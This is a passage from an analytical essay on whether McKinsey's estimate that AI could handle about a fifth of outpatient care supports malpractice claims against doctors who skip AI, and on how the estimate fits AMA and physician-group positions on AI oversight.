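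These problems matter more for Kennedy's plan than for an ordinary clinic, because he wants patients to consult the AI themselves. Giving the chatbot a full medical record would fill some of the gaps, but the record wouldn't include a new symptom, such as chest pain that started that morning and that the patient attributes to something they ate.

### From a share of care to negligence

Millon's claim needs the most help. For a doctor to be liable for not consulting AI, three things have to be true in the case at hand:

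1. The AI's advice would have led to a better decision.
2. A reasonably competent doctor would have asked for it.
3. The patient came to harm that the advice would have prevented.

McKinsey's estimate doesn't establish any of these. It covers work that AI can do itself, whereas Millon was talking about AI helping a doctor who does the work. An AI that renews blood pressure prescriptions flawlessly might not help an oncologist choose a chemotherapy drug. The Kenyan trial, the best direct evidence on AI as an adviser in primary care, found no clear reduction in treatment failures.

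It is also hard to argue that every competent doctor now consults AI. In the AMA's survey, 81% of physicians used it professionally, but that includes using it to write notes. Taken literally, Millon's sentence means that the 19% who didn't use it commit malpractice with every patient.

A better argument for his view is that courts occasionally decide that a whole profession has been too lax. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the supreme court of Washington State found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a 32-year-old woman a glaucoma test, even though their colleagues didn't routinely test patients under 40. The judges reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless and that the disease could blind her. A lawyer could say much the same about typing a question into a chatbot. But a chatbot, unlike an eye pressure test, can produce a confidently worded but mistaken treatment plan,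 which a doctor can't check in a few seconds. Whether the comparison holds depends on how often AI advice is right and how long it takes to verify, not on what share of outpatient care AI can perform.

Millon's claim fails as he worded it because malpractice requires harm. A doctor who skips the AI and treats the patient correctly has not committed malpractice. Doctors also face the opposite risk, which the malpractice insurer Richard Anderson described, if they follow AI advice that departs from accepted practice. A cautious doctor could satisfy both Millon and Anderson by consulting the AI and then doing what other doctors do, but that would remove much of the reason for consulting it.

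### Does the estimate contradict the physicians?

If McKinsey meant supervised care, its estimate is consistent with the joint statement, since the AI would be one of the new tools the groups say they welcome.

If McKinsey meant autonomous care, the estimate is harder to reconcile with the groups' position but still doesn't contradict it. The groups wrote about how people should develop and use AI, while the estimate concerns what AI can do. Someone could accept that AI can handle 160 million office visits a year and still want it kept away from most of them until trials show it is safe. Clinicians would also still provide at least 78% of outpatient care.

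The AMA's own positions are stricter than the joint statement. In June, its delegates adopted policies saying that AI should remain subject to physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). John Whyte, the association's chief executive, said at the time that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". This is a claim about what AI can do as well as a policy position, and it conflicts with McKinsey's estimate if McKinsey meant autonomous care and the visits it counted require judgement.

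The AMA would probably reply that McKinsey overestimated the technology, but it would need evidence about the visits McKinsey counted. It could instead argue that the visits AI can handle are too routine to need judgement. However, Utah's medical board has argued the opposite even about prescription renewals, and a physicians' association is unlikely to want to tell its members that up to about a fifth of their work needs no judgement.

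Two other AMA documents leave more room for McKinsey's estimate. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports on an August framework in which the association insists that doctors remain central to patient care, which they could do even if AI handled a fifth of it. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine. If only licensed people can practise medicine, then AI doesn't practise it, however many patients it treats. That would settle who may use the title of doctor, but McKinsey's estimate concerns how much of the work AI can do.

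### The point on which both sides agree

McKinsey's figure may be most relevant to Hilliard's statement to Perrone that AI will help doctors work faster and give them "more time to treat and care for patients". The six groups do not dispute this. If McKinsey counted clinician hours, it measured something close to what Hilliard described.

On that reading, 16% to 22% of a half-hour visit is about five to six and a half minutes, which is enough to ask about a second problem or explain a new drug properly. In the six-minute visit Kennedy described, it is 58 to 79 seconds.
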